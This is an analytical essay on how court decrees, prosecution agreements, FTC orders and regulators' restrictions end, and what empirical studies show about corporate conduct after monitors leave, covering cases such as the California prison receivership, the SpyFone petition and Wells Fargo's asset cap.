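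In *Plata*, a lawsuit that California prisoners filed in 2001 over their medical care, Judge Thelton Henderson found the care so poor that he put it under a receiver, who took over in 2006. Since 2015 the receiver has returned medical care to the state one prison at a time, starting with Folsom, and can reverse each handover. The state's inspector general examines each prison, but the receiver also weighs other data on care, so a prison that passes the inspection may still have to wait for the handover.

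If care deteriorates, the receiver can take the prison back without a new lawsuit. The receivership is due to end only when the state has regained every prison and the central management functions, and has kept up the quality of care for a year. The exit is staged, with something close to a re-entry trigger, although the receiver decides case by case. The overseer can therefore see how a prison performs without supervision while supervision is still easy to restore, which neither Orrick nor the judge in Oklahoma City could do. The process is also slow, and the receivership was still running ten years after Folsom's return.

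### Release by political decision

All of these tests depend on someone wanting to hold the supervised body to its decree. In many cases that party is the Justice Department, whose priorities change with elections. In May 2025 it dropped the Minneapolis and Louisville police cases before either city had reached an exit test. At the same time, it closed investigations of six other police forces and withdrew its findings against them.

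The department argued that the decrees were too broad, would be expensive for cities and would transfer control of the police from local communities to unelected monitors. It also said investigators under the previous administration had relied on flawed methods and treated statistical disparities as proof of intentional discrimination. Critics answered that the investigators had documented individual cases of excessive force as well as statistics, and that withdrawing the findings left residents with no federal remedy unless they sued on their own. Minneapolis still had a separate court-enforced agreement with the state's human rights agency.

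Some school cases, by contrast, had hardly moved in decades. In September 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced the dismissal of more than 50 desegregation cases, all more than half a century old. Harmeet Dhillon, the head of its civil rights division, said the oversight did "not reflect the reality of those classrooms today" and that districts could now spend the money on pupils. The department said it was reviewing cases one by one and would seek dismissal after concluding that a district had eliminated its dual system.

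The age of these cases counts in the government's favour, because the Supreme Court has held that court supervision is meant to be temporary and that the link to old violations weakens over time. But the announcement gave no evidence about any particular district, and under the Oklahoma City and DeKalb rulings a district is supposed to prove its case to a judge. When the government and the district both want supervision to end, there may be nobody in court to argue against it. Civil rights lawyers who oppose such dismissals say that a lack of court activity may mean only that the government stopped checking. They value even a dormant order because families can use it to challenge a school closure or a new attendance boundary. Once the order is gone, families have to bring a new constitutional case, as Marshall pointed out in 1991. Some studies have found that segregation rose after districts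 were released.

Who brought the original lawsuit therefore matters. Private plaintiffs can continue a case after the government stops pursuing it, provided they are parties to it and can pay their lawyers. Oakland's decree came from a private lawsuit, so no federal administration could have dropped it, and the plaintiffs' lawyers were still on the case in September 2026, when they told Orrick about the missed deadline.

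## Exit terms in corporate agreements and regulators' orders

Most companies under supervision have an agreement or order with an end date, and the prosecutors or regulators who negotiated it decide whether to shorten or extend the term. These companies don't have to persuade a judge to release them. Their supervision therefore tends to end because time has passed, and much of the argument is about how long the term should be.

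### How prosecutors' agreements end

The Justice Department's basic rules come from *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008), a memo by Craig Morford, then acting deputy attorney general. He told prosecutors to base the length of an agreement on the company's problems and the measures needed to fix them. They were to consider how serious and widespread the misconduct was, whether senior managers took part, the company's record and culture, and how far the fixes had progressed.

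Morford also wanted most agreements to let the government extend the monitor's term if the company had not met its obligations, and end the agreement early if the company showed that circumstances had changed enough to remove the need for a monitor. His two examples of such a change were the company leaving the line of business where the crime took place, and a firm with an effective compliance programme buying the company. Neither example involves good behaviour, so on this reasoning a company that simply did what it had promised would keep its monitor for the full term.

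When the agreement's term ends, prosecutors drop the charges or, if they never filed any, close the matter. If they conclude that the company has breached the agreement, as they did with the aircraft maker Boeing in 2024, they can extend the supervision or prosecute.

In agreements with the department's Criminal Division, the company's leaders must also certify at the end, under penalty of law, that they have put in place an effective compliance programme reasonably designed to prevent the same misconduct. This gives them a personal stake in the outcome. But the certificate covers the programme's design more than its results, so Bristol-Myers Squibb's managers could probably have signed one in 2007, shortly before the company's next settlement.

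### Who gets a monitor

Since 2008 the Department of Justice has repeatedly changed its policy on when a company needs a monitor. *Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2018) told prosecutors to favour one "only where" the need and benefit were clear relative to the cost. Brian Benczkowski, who headed the Criminal Division, said that about one in three corporate settlements over the previous five years had involved a monitor, JD Supra reported. The other companies had no independent person checking them on the prosecutors' behalf at any point in their terms.

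In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, withdrew any earlier guidance suggesting that monitors were "disfavored or are the exception", in a speech quoted by Mondaq. Her accompanying memo kept the language about need and benefit but dropped the word "only", according to a passage quoted by the law firm Katten. Critics complained that the department chose monitors in secret and gave them little guidance on the scope of their work. Monaco responded in September 2022 with a second memo, on how to decide whether a company needs a monitor, choose one and oversee the work, according to Mondaq. In March 2023 the Criminal Division issued its own version, which set no presumption for or against monitors and listed ten factors to consider, according to the client note *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors and Monitor Selection Considerations* (Barofsky, Schrantz and colleagues, 2023).

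Policy swung back in May 2025. Matthew Galeotti, the new head of the division, wrote that prosecutors must impose monitors only when a company cannot be expected to reform without one. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, reduced the test to four factors:

- the risk that the company will repeat a crime that significantly affects US interests
- whether another regulator already watches the company closely enough
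- how good its compliance programme and culture are at the time of the settlement
- whether it can test and update its own controls

The second factor fits Ford and Hess's point about regulators that have their own examiners. But Galeotti added that prosecutors may have more reason to impose a monitor if the company committed crimes while such a regulator was supervising it.

These memos are mostly about whether to appoint a monitor, but their questions would also help in deciding when to remove one. One question in the 2018 memo was whether the company had tested its improvements to show that they would prevent or detect similar misconduct. Galeotti asked whether new controls had been in place long enough to show that they work. A company that can answer yes two years into an agreement has a much better case for release than one that can show only that two years have passed.

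Galeotti also tightened control of the monitor's fees. Each agreement must cap hourly rates, and the monitor must submit a budget for the whole job and get the division's approval before each phase of the review. These rules weaken the monitor's incentive to prolong the work, but they could also discourage a monitor from following up an unexpected problem late in the term, since any extra work needs written approval.

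The Morford memo also called for companies to promise not to hire their monitor for at least a year after the monitorship, and the 2018 and 2025 memos raised this to two years. A monitor who hopes for a job with the company has a reason to write a favorable final report.

### The early terminations of 2025

On the same day, Galeotti (2025) said in *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime* that agreements should last no more than three years except in "exceedingly rare cases". He ordered a review of every existing agreement to see whether it should end early, and said the division was also reviewing every monitorship. Prosecutors were to consider how much time had passed since the settlement, whether the company's risks had fallen substantially, how far its corrective measures and compliance programme had progressed, and whether it had reported the misconduct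 itself.

By then the division had ended several agreements early because it judged that the companies had met the terms. Galeotti named none of them, but said that a company whose agreement continued was not necessarily failing. About six months later, Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* distinguished monitorships that the department had ended early from others that remained in place.

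Galeotti's grounds for release are broader than Morford's. A fall in risk and a mature compliance programme are good evidence that a company needs less supervision. Self-reporting is weaker evidence, because it came before the agreement and prosecutors could already have rewarded it with a lower fine or a shorter term. It may still suggest that the managers are honest, if the same managers are still in place.

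The review could have produced useful evidence on whether early release is safe if the department had published the companies' names and the reasons for its decisions. Even then, a low rate of new offences among the released companies would not show that the others could have left early too, because prosecutors presumably released the companies that worried them least.

### Why FTC orders last 20 years

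Orders from the Federal Trade Commission last far longer because the agency's early powers were limited. In 1914 Congress let the FTC order a company to stop an unfair practice but not fine it. From 1938 a company that violated a final order owed up to $5,000 per violation. Since the FTC could not penalize a company until it was under an order, it made sense for the order never to expire. Villafranco and deLorimier (2025), in *FTC Consumer Protection Orders*, trace this history and argue that this reasoning no longer fits the agency. Before 1995, an order's main prohibitions generally lasted indefinitely, while supplementary duties such as record-keeping usually lapsed after five or ten years.

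In August 1995 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that its future administrative orders would ordinarily end after 20 years. FTC (1995) then extended the policy to existing orders, and thousands of them expired on 2 January 1996. The agency chose automatic expiry because reviewing each order would probably have cost more than keeping a few old ones in force was worth. Of 22 public comments, 21 supported the rule. The other, from AARP, which represents older Americans, opposed any expiry date for the main prohibitions in consumer protection orders.

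The 20-year term restarts from the filing date if the government files a complaint in federal court alleging that the company has violated the order. For example, an order issued in 1990 would normally end in 2010, but a complaint in 2005 would extend it to 2025, and another in 2020 would extend it to 2040. The extension applies only to the defendants named in the complaint. If the court dismisses the case or finds no violation, the extension lapses unless the government wins on appeal.

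This is close to a re-entry trigger, but it works only while the order is in force. A company that breaks the same promise in year 21, after the order has expired, faces an ordinary new case. The order is also extended only if the government sues, so a violation that nobody notices, or that the agency settles informally, does not extend it.

The FTC left out orders that it obtains from federal courts. It reasoned in 1995 that these orders usually dealt with serious fraud and that, because none had yet been in force for 20 years, it had little experience of whether they outlived their purpose. Most of these orders still have no end date. In 2017 a witness told a Senate committee that two-thirds of the orders the FTC entered were court orders.

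### Reopening an order: the SpyFone case

A company that wants to leave an administrative order early can ask the FTC to reopen it. The company must show that the law or the facts have changed so much that the order is unnecessary or unfair, or that the public interest requires a change. It must support its request with specific facts in a sworn statement, and the public gets 30 days to comment. Even if the commissioners reopen the order, they can leave it unchanged.

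Scott Zuckerman failed this test in December 2025. His company, which traded as SpyFone, sold apps that let a buyer secretly read another person's text messages and track their location. One could also record calls. The apps appeared in the phone's settings as "System Service", so the owner was unlikely to notice them. In 2018 an intruder obtained data on about 2,200 people. Zuckerman told customers that he had brought in security firms and would work with the police, but he did neither.

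Under a 2021 FTC order, Zuckerman agreed to stay out of the surveillance business. He also agreed to run a security programme, with an outside assessment every two years, at any business he controlled that collected personal information online. In June 2025 he asked the FTC to cancel the order or exempt his new businesses. He argued that SpyFone had closed, that his other work had nothing to do with it, and that compliance was costing him more than $100,000 a year.

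In its refusal, the FTC wrote that changes the parties could reasonably have foreseen when they negotiated an order are not grounds for changing it. SpyFone's closure was foreseeable because the order itself banned its business. The commissioners also found Zuckerman's complaint about cost contradictory. The order would demand little of his new businesses unless they collected personal information, in which case they needed the safeguards. The outside assessments showed that they collected a lot of it. Zuckerman gave no revenue figures, so the commissioners could not tell whether $100,000 was a heavy burden.

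Zuckerman's record made the decision easier. In 2023 FTC staff told him that his first assessment was inadequate because the assessor had accepted assurances without looking at other evidence. A second assessor found the security programme adequate in February 2024 but listed two areas for improvement. The commissioners said that he had been out of compliance in three of the previous four years and that some problems remained unresolved.

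Keeping this order seems right, but the reasoning about foreseeable changes could make it hard for a better-behaved company to get out of its order. Morford treated leaving the offending business as a good reason to end supervision, while the FTC treated it as the expected result of the order. Years of good compliance are foreseeable too, so a company with a clean record would probably have to argue from the public interest that the order now does more harm than good.

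Villafranco and deLorimier found only three petitions to change consumer protection orders of this kind between 1995 and May 2025. The retailer Sears argued that an order written for desktop software forced it to handle disclosures in its phone apps differently from its competitors, and won. The FTC granted part of a request from the vitamin seller GNC. AOL, an internet provider, wanted to confirm customers' consent electronically instead of by first-class post, which its settlements with several states already required. It withdrew its petition after the FTC declined to recommend the change and asked for more data. The small number of petitions could mean that companies think the process is hopeless, or that most of them find their orders tolerable.

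Villafranco and deLorimier describe an even stricter test for federal court orders, the "grievous wrong" standard from the 1932 meatpacking case. The Supreme Court has since declined to apply it to public bodies. A judge might still be less flexible with a company than with a public body, but the standard is probably not as strict as they suggest.

### The dispute over the 20-year term

John Villafranco has led the recent campaign for shorter orders. He and deLorimier work for Kelley Drye & Warren, a law firm that defends companies before the FTC. The Washington Legal Foundation, which promotes free enterprise, published their paper. They suggest that the FTC either set the length of each order case by case, end every order after five years, or limit orders to ten years with shorter periods for some duties. Villafranco argued for a term of five to ten years in *The FTC’s 20-Year-Consent-Order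 Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). He wrote that, in his firm's experience, compliance often costs a business tens of millions of dollars over the life of an order.

His best evidence is about when violations occur. Between January 2018 and May 2025, the FTC brought at least 21 actions against people or companies already under a consumer protection order. Twelve came within five years of the order, another five within ten, and four later.

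These figures understate the difference between new and old orders, because there are more old orders than new ones. If the FTC issues the same number of orders every year and each lasts 20 years, a quarter of the orders in force are less than five years old and half are more than ten years old. The first group led to 12 actions and the second to 4, so on that assumption an order less than five years old is about six times as likely to lead to an action as one more than ten years old.

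However, the list makes some late cases look early. It measures the time to a 2023 action against Facebook from a 2020 revision of the company's order, although the original order was from 2012. The four late cases are also important despite being few. They include actions against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, 13 years after its order, and Twitter, now X Corp., 11 years after its order. If the orders had expired after ten years, the FTC would have had to pursue both companies without them.

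A company may have few recorded violations in the second decade of an order because it has reformed, in which case the order is a waste of money, or because the order still deters it. FTC staff may also watch old orders less closely than new ones. Counting violations under existing orders cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be to study January 1996, when thousands of orders expired on one day solely because of their age. Researchers could compare the later conduct of those companies with that of companies whose orders were slightly too recent to expire.

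Villafranco and deLorimier also compare the length of the FTC's orders with that of other agencies' orders. Of the orders that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had issued since May 2023, 73 per cent were set to end completely after five years, and another 13 per cent were set to end after five years except for particular provisions. At the Federal Communications Commission, about two-thirds of orders issued over the same period were set to end after three years. Villafranco adds that the Justice Department's competition decrees generally last seven to ten years. The FTC's orders are plainly longer, but some of these agencies have less need for long orders. The CFPB can send examiners into large banks whether or not they are under an order, while the FTC has no similar power over most of the companies it regulates.

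The argument that the FTC now has other ways to obtain money is only partly convincing. The agency can seek penalties for a first offence where a specific rule applies, which it could not do in 1938. But in 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the agency from recovering consumers' money under a provision it had used to take companies straight to court. An existing order is more valuable to the agency when its other powers are weaker.

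About 21 of the 27 public comments on Zuckerman's petition opposed it, and they contain much of the case for long supervision. One commenter argued that security audits and regular reports are standard in privacy settlements and "hardly punitive for a company operating in good faith". Others wrote that he had accepted the terms knowingly, and that an order loses its force if one side can escape it later. Many stressed that the order also deterred other app makers. These are good arguments against releasing someone with Zuckerman's record, but they are less persuasive as a defence of 20 years for everyone, since a ten-year order can require the same audits.

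The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has largely accepted the critics' point. In an interview with MLex (2026) published in June, he said he had asked staff to examine whether the 20-year term still made sense and that the term was "not in step" with the rest of the government. He thought 20 years could suit a business built on fraud but was probably unnecessary for a legitimate company that had committed a less flagrant violation. He said the agency might adopt a shorter standard term or set each order's term according to the offence and the risk of recurrence, but he gave no timetable. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the agency, has also called for reform, complaining of "multi-decade orders" in a committee statement, *Cruz Lauds Success at FTC, Calls for Consent Decree Reform*.

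The FTC's practice has changed before its formal policy. Inside Privacy describes proposed ten-year orders for two companies with serious security failures: Illuminate Education, from which hackers obtained data on more than 10 million students, and Illusory Systems, whose customers lost more than $100 million in assets. The FTC has also reversed course on its case against the AI writing service Rytr, and X Corp. has asked the agency to end the order against it. But the formal policy had not changed by August 2026, when Bridegan and Karman (2026), in *You Settled With the FTC; Now Comes a 20-Year Consent Decree*, advised companies to use Ferguson's remarks as leverage in negotiations.

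If an agency fits the term to the risk instead of using the same term for every company, it has to predict at settlement how long a company will take to reform. Prosecutors already try to do this. An overseer can avoid having to predict by ending oversight when the company has finished the required work.

### Wells Fargo and a limit without a date

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, a large American bank, from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank's employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The order gave no end date for the cap. To have it lifted, the bank had to write plans for better board oversight and risk management, get the Federal Reserve's approval for them, carry them out and complete an independent review.

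The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it, after concluding that the bank had met these conditions. Other parts of the order stayed in force, so the exit was staged.

The cap on Wells Fargo's growth differed from a monitor's fees or a reporting duty because it became more expensive with time. Each year that competitors grew and Wells Fargo could not, its shareholders lost more potential profit, which gave them reason to press managers to finish the reforms. A company under a 20-year FTC order has no such incentive, because the order ends on the same day whether the company reforms in the first year or the nineteenth.

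An exit condition like this also has risks. The Federal Reserve wrote the conditions and decided whether the bank had met them, so the bank could not know how long the cap would last. The prospect of growing again also gave the bank a strong reason to concentrate on passing the review, which makes a peak before exit most likely. The case shows that a costly restriction can keep a bank working on its controls for seven years, but whether those controls will last can only be judged after 2025.

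### The instruments compared

The last column of the table separates what an overseer can do during supervision from what it can do afterwards.

| Instrument | Usual length | Exit condition | Who decides | What extends or restores supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court consent decree | No fixed length; often many years | Substantial compliance, a lasting remedy or changed circumstances | A judge | Before release, a judge's order; afterwards, a new lawsuit |
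| Court decree over a prison | Either side can seek an end after two years | No current and ongoing violation that still requires the decree | A judge | A new lawsuit |
| Deferred or non-prosecution agreement | Up to three years under the 2025 policy | The term ends and company leaders certify the compliance programme, or prosecutors release the company early | Prosecutors | Before release, an extension or prosecution for breach; afterwards, a new case |
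| FTC administrative order | 20 years by default; ten in some recent settlements | The date passes, or the company shows changed conditions or a public interest in release | The FTC | Before expiry, a court complaint alleging a violation restarts the 20 years; afterwards, a new case |
| FTC order from a federal court | Usually no end date | A judge finds that continued enforcement is no longer fair | A judge | Before release, contempt proceedings; afterwards, a new case |
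| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau order | Usually five years | The date passes, or the bureau grants early release | The bureau | A new enforcement action |
| Federal Reserve cap on Wells Fargo | No end date; lasted seven years | The bank carries out approved plans and completes an independent review | The Federal Reserve | A new restriction |

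## Statistical studies of companies after oversight

*Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) was the first large study of what companies do after a monitor leaves. It covers 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department reached with listed companies between 2001 and 2019. Fifty-nine of the agreements required a monitor, who stayed for 31 months on average. While the monitor was there, these companies had 18 to 25 per cent fewer violations than companies with an agreement but no monitor. After the monitor left, the difference mostly disappeared.

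This is roughly what the deterrence account predicts, and it is the best available evidence on corporate monitors. But it is weaker than it first appears, and the same tables contain a hint that one kind of reform lasted.

### How the comparison works

Prosecutors tend to send monitors to the worse cases. The monitored companies paid larger penalties and had fewer independent directors, and companies that reported their own misconduct were about 20 percentage points less likely to get a monitor. Comparing monitored companies with ordinary ones would therefore be misleading, so Gallo and colleagues compared them with the 134 cases in which a company signed an agreement without a monitor. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much each group's violations changed instead of how many violations each group had.

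Their simplest model compares violations with those in the years before the original misconduct ended, allowing for changes that affected all the companies. During the agreements, violations were about 12 per cent higher than in those years in the unmonitored group and about 14 per cent lower in the monitored group. The monitored group's violations therefore fell 23 per cent relative to the unmonitored group's (0.86/1.12 = 0.77). After the agreements ended, violations were 3 per cent above the starting level in the unmonitored group and 6 per cent below it in the monitored group. The remaining gap of 9 per cent could easily be chance.

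The comparison cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as the threat of a revived prosecution, which every company with an agreement faces until the agreement ends. The design assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends if nobody had appointed monitors. Their trends were parallel in the years before the agreements, which supports this assumption but can't prove that they would have stayed parallel.

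The researchers repeated the analysis in several ways to make the monitored and unmonitored companies more alike. They grouped companies by size, penalty, board independence and other features, and compared monitored and unmonitored companies within each group. They gave more weight to unmonitored companies that resembled monitored ones. They also compared the wording of the agreements, leaving out the passages about monitors, and dropped companies whose agreement had no close match.

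| Comparison | While the monitor was there | After the monitor left |
|---|---|---|
| All companies with agreements | 23% fewer violations | 9% fewer |
| Grouped by company and agreement features | 25% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Weighted towards similar companies | 27% fewer | 2% fewer |
| Matched on the wording of the agreement | 18% fewer | 2% fewer |

None of the figures in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero, but this doesn't show that nothing lasted. In the simplest model, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the period after the monitor left runs from about 26 per cent fewer violations to 12 per cent more. An effect that persisted in full would fall just inside that range. The other comparisons make full persistence less likely, but they use mostly the same monitored companies, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence.

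A separate problem with the second comparison is that violations at the monitored companies had already fallen by about 17 per cent, relative to the others, between the end of the misconduct and the start of the agreement. The monitors can't have caused that fall, because they hadn't started work yet. However, the estimate is only weakly significant, and the other comparisons show no similar fall.

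### What the violations are

The violations come from Violation Tracker, the non-profit Good Jobs First's database of penalties from 47 federal agencies. Gallo and colleagues counted 8,820 violations over 20 years. They left out the coal company Alpha Natural Resources, which bought Massey Energy, because it had 3,840 violations, compared with a median of 20 per company.

About 37 per cent of the violations concerned employment, including workplace safety, and 25 per cent concerned the environment. Foreign bribery accounted for only about 2 per cent, although 27 of the 59 monitors came from foreign bribery cases. The study therefore judges those monitors largely by employment and environmental violations. The results hardly changed when the researchers removed violations of the type that had led to the agreement, so they mostly reflect a company's general conduct. Having a monitor may make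 managers more careful about everything. The count can't show whether bribery resumed, and it gives a major fraud the same weight as a minor safety fine.

The effect is also smaller in absolute terms than the article's figures imply. The article gives a reduction of 8 to 12 violations per company, but this comes from applying the percentages to the average company's total of 46 violations over the whole 20 years. At that rate, a company would have about six violations during a 31-month monitorship, so the reduction would be more like one or two. The researchers put the average cost of a monitorship at $30 million to $50 million, which is a lot to spend to avoid one or two penalties of average importance, but may be very little if one of them would have been for another large fraud.

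Violation Tracker also does not identify the year of the misconduct, according to Syrena Shirley's 2023 working paper on prosecution settlements, *Crime and Punishment*. She estimated from prosecutions and accounting cases that punishment follows misconduct by two to four years. If that applied to everything in the database, many penalties recorded during a 31-month monitorship would be for earlier conduct, and many recorded just after it ended would be for conduct during the monitorship, as happened at Bristol-Myers Squibb. Workplace safety fines probably arrive much sooner, so the problem is likely to be less serious for most of these violations, but the whole result still depends on uncertain dates.

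### Whether inspectors looked away

Other agencies might inspect a company less while it has a monitor, then resume normal inspections afterwards. Recorded violations would then fall and rise even if the company's conduct never changed. Gallo and colleagues tested this using inspections by the US Environmental Protection Agency and reported no significant difference between the two groups.

Fewer inspections could explain the fall in violations during monitorships, but the pattern after release counts against this. Among companies that the agency inspected at least once, the monitored ones had about 23 per cent fewer inspections during the monitorship than the comparison would predict. This estimate is too imprecise to exclude chance, but the drop is as large as the fall in violations. After release, inspections remained about 20 per cent lower, on an equally imprecise estimate, while violations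 went back up. If fewer inspections had produced the fall in violations, that fall should have lasted too.

The researchers also calculated that hidden differences between the groups could explain away the effect during the monitorship only if they were at least twice as strong as the differences the model already includes. However, prosecutors see evidence about a company's managers that no database records, and they may well base their decisions about monitors on it.

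The results fit a step back better than the other patterns that theory predicts. In the year-by-year averages, violations at monitored companies fell during the agreements, and the two groups converged again afterwards. With so few monitored companies, an immediate return is hard to distinguish from one that took two or three years. The main estimates also average over the whole monitorship, so they would not show whether companies made an extra effort in the final months.

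### Talk about ethics

To find out how monitors reduced violations, Gallo and colleagues looked for changes in companies' norms. They used transcripts of the unscripted question-and-answer part of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors and analysts. They trained a language model to find words used in similar contexts to "ethics" and "compliance", then measured how much of each transcript consisted of these words, giving more weight to distinctive ones.

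This score rose by 24 to 28 per cent, relative to unmonitored companies, while the monitor was there. The estimated gain was slightly larger after the monitorship (0.27 to 0.34 points) than during it (0.26 to 0.31 points), but the later estimates are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers write that the improvement did not persist, but a fairer conclusion is that nobody can tell from these data whether executives stopped talking about ethics.

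Executives' talk about compliance is a weak measure anyway, because analysts are likely to ask about compliance when a company has a monitor, and an executive has to answer. A further analysis was meant to show that monitors reduced violations by changing norms, but the effect attributed to norms is tiny compared with the overall fall in violations. The effect also has a positive sign in the published table, which, read literally, means that the change in norms went with slightly more violations.

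The most hopeful finding about monitors is that the same score stayed higher after release at companies whose monitor had done the job before (about a quarter of monitors had) and at companies where the monitor had stayed longer. This could mean that overseers should choose experienced monitors and give them more time. But both results are significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the researchers had collected about a dozen characteristics of monitors and monitorships. At that level, about one test in ten gives a significant result by chance when no real link exists. Neither experience nor length of stay was significantly linked to violations, although the researchers caution that the sample was small for such a test.

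### A change that may have lasted

In about half of the agreements, prosecutors also required changes to the board of directors, such as a new committee, more independent directors or extra reporting to the board. Gallo and colleagues included these requirements in their analysis mainly to separate their effects from the monitor's, but the estimates are interesting in themselves.

In the full sample, companies with required board changes had about 19 per cent fewer violations during the agreement than companies without them, and 15 per cent fewer afterwards. When the researchers grouped similar companies, the figures were 23 and 24 per cent. Neither comparison showed a significant gap before the agreement. These results come much closer to showing a lasting effect than any of the results for monitors. A board committee remains after the monitor has gone, and the results fit the advice from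 Ford and Hess, and from Arlen and Kahan, to change who holds authority inside the company.

In the full sample, companies required to change their accounting practices had about 26 per cent fewer violations after the agreement, an even better result than for board changes. But these companies already had significantly fewer violations before they signed, so whatever made them different came before the requirement. Prosecutors didn't assign board changes at random either, so the board result is only a promising lead, though it would be worth testing in a study designed for that purpose.

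### What monitored companies lost

After their monitorships ended, companies applied for fewer patents than companies that had not been monitored. The estimate implies a fall of about 43 per cent, though the article reports it as 43 patents. The patents' value, as measured by share price movements when they were granted, fell by 56 per cent. Research spending had already dropped during the monitorship, as would be expected if monitors made managers cautious and that caution took time to affect patent applications.

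All three results are significant only at the 10 per cent level. If they are right, managers had a commercial reason to relax controls once they could, as the researchers themselves suggest. However, the loss of innovation continued after the improvement in compliance ended, which fits their account a little awkwardly. If companies had abandoned caution, innovation should have recovered too, unless restarting research projects takes longer than relaxing controls.

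*The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance* (De Franco, Small and Wahid, 2019), a preliminary draft, compared 109 companies that had deferred or non-prosecution agreements with 496 that the government prosecuted. After three years, the companies with agreements had share returns 21 percentage points lower than the prosecuted companies, and their growth in both sales and staff was about 11 points lower. The draft did not examine reoffending. Its results are relevant to compliance only because an expensive agreement gives managers a strong reason to satisfy its terms and then cut spending on controls.

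### Deferred prosecution and guilty pleas

Another way to judge supervision is to compare it with conviction. Shirley collected 127 deferred or non-prosecution agreements and 85 guilty pleas by American public companies from 2001 to 2018. After a company's first agreement, its chance in a given year of committing a crime that prosecutors later pursued fell by 14 percentage points. It did not fall after a guilty plea, and the difference was statistically significant.

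Nearly three-quarters of the agreements concerned financial crimes such as bribery and fraud, while most of the pleas concerned matters such as pollution, food and medicines. When Shirley looked at financial crimes alone, the advantage of agreements disappeared. The fall was 18 points after an agreement and 21 points after a plea, although the second figure is based on at most 18 pleas and is very imprecise.

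By contrast, a company's chance of having a regulatory violation rose by 7 percentage points after an agreement and did not change after a plea, though this difference could be due to chance. The chance of a financial crime rose by 15 points after a plea and 9 after an agreement. The increase is only partly consistent with what Gallo and colleagues found, although Shirley considers it consistent. They found that monitored companies returned to roughly their old level of violations, not that they got worse than before. Shirley found that having a monitor had no additional effect on repeat crimes.

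Shirley's "after" period begins in the year the company settles, which is the study's main weakness for judging exit. It combines the period of supervision with the years that follow, so a company that behaved well for three years and then relapsed could look the same as one that improved slightly but permanently. The convicted companies were also under some supervision, with an average probation of 23.5 months, compared with 28 months for the others. The study therefore helps in choosing a settlement, but it can't distinguish the four patterns from one another.

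Prosecutors also control the outcome these studies measure. There is some evidence that they are reluctant to bring a second case against a company they have just agreed not to prosecute, which would make the agreements seem to prevent crime even if they do not.

### Counting repeat offenders

*Soft on Corporate Crime* (Claypool 2019), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, identified 38 companies that faced new federal criminal enforcement after signing a deferred or non-prosecution agreement. These companies accounted for 78 (15 per cent) of the 535 agreements the Justice Department had made since 1992. Twenty-four of the 38 companies received another such agreement. Claypool concluded that the agreements "do not prevent corporate recidivism".

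They obviously don't prevent all of it. But the 15 per cent is a share of agreements, not companies, and it includes each repeat offender's first agreement. If each of the other 457 agreements was with a different company, then 38 of 495 companies reoffended, or about 8 per cent. Even that number is hard to use, because companies that signed in 2018 had barely had time to reoffend by 2019, and some crimes are never discovered.

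The larger problem is that the figure has no baseline. We can't tell whether the agreements failed without knowing how many of the same companies would have reoffended after a conviction, or after no action at all. An 8 per cent rate is a success if 20 per cent would have reoffended otherwise, but it means the agreements did harm if only 4 per cent would have.

Convicted companies in general are too small to serve as the comparison group. About 70 per cent of the 4,946 companies that the federal government prosecuted between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees, according to Public Citizen's *During Biden’s Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell to a Record Low*, whereas 36 of Claypool's 38 companies were among the world's largest listed companies. Size alone produces repeat offenders. If every business unit has a 2 per cent chance of committing a federal crime in a decade,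 a company with 50 independent units has a 64 per cent chance of at least one offence, even though its units are no worse than a single-unit company's.

Claypool's figures are more useful for showing how the department responded when companies broke their agreements. Twelve of the 38 companies faced new enforcement before an earlier agreement had expired. Another nine faced it within 18 months of release, some of them for conduct during the agreement. The department did not penalise any of these 21 companies for breach. Across all 535 agreements, it penalised breaches only seven times, extending the agreement in four cases and prosecuting in three.

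This helps explain why a company might not fear its agreement or the end of it. Monitors may have reduced violations by making them more likely to be discovered, since the unmonitored companies in Gallo and colleagues' study faced the same formal threat of prosecution and showed no improvement. Monitors' reports could settle much of this, but most remain secret. Tomy told Chicago Booth, the business school where she works, that the findings show a need for more transparency.

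### Contractors that kept changing

The strongest evidence on the other side concerns hiring. For decades, American companies with sizeable federal contracts had to take affirmative action, which meant checking whether they employed fewer people from minority groups than they should, setting goals and trying to meet them. This duty ended when a company stopped being a contractor.

In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), Conrad Miller used these changes to study what happens when a duty starts and stops. Large private employers had to report their employees' race to the government every year whether or not they held contracts, so Miller could follow the same workplaces before, during and after the duty. He compared workplaces that became contractors at different times with others that had not changed status. Five years after a workplace first came under the duty,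 the Black share of its employees was on average 0.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The share continued to rise at a similar pace after the duty ended.

Slow staff turnover alone can't explain why the share of Black workers kept rising in Miller's data. If 10 per cent of a workplace's staff are Black, a fifth of staff leave each year, and 15 per cent of new recruits are Black, the share rises to 13.4 per cent after five years. If recruitment then returns to 10 per cent, the share falls to 11.7 per cent over the next three years. The same arithmetic applies to police forces that hire under a court order. The employers in Miller's data must therefore have continued to recruit a higher proportion of Black workers than they already employed, or become better at keeping them.

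Miller's explanation is that the duty led employers to invest in better ways of assessing applicants. An employer that had relied on informal impressions might introduce a structured process and find that it identified good candidates whom the old methods had missed. These conditions strongly favour the learning account, because going back to the old methods would mean hiring worse people. By contrast, a company that bribes officials or neglects safety equipment can save or make money each time it breaks the rules.

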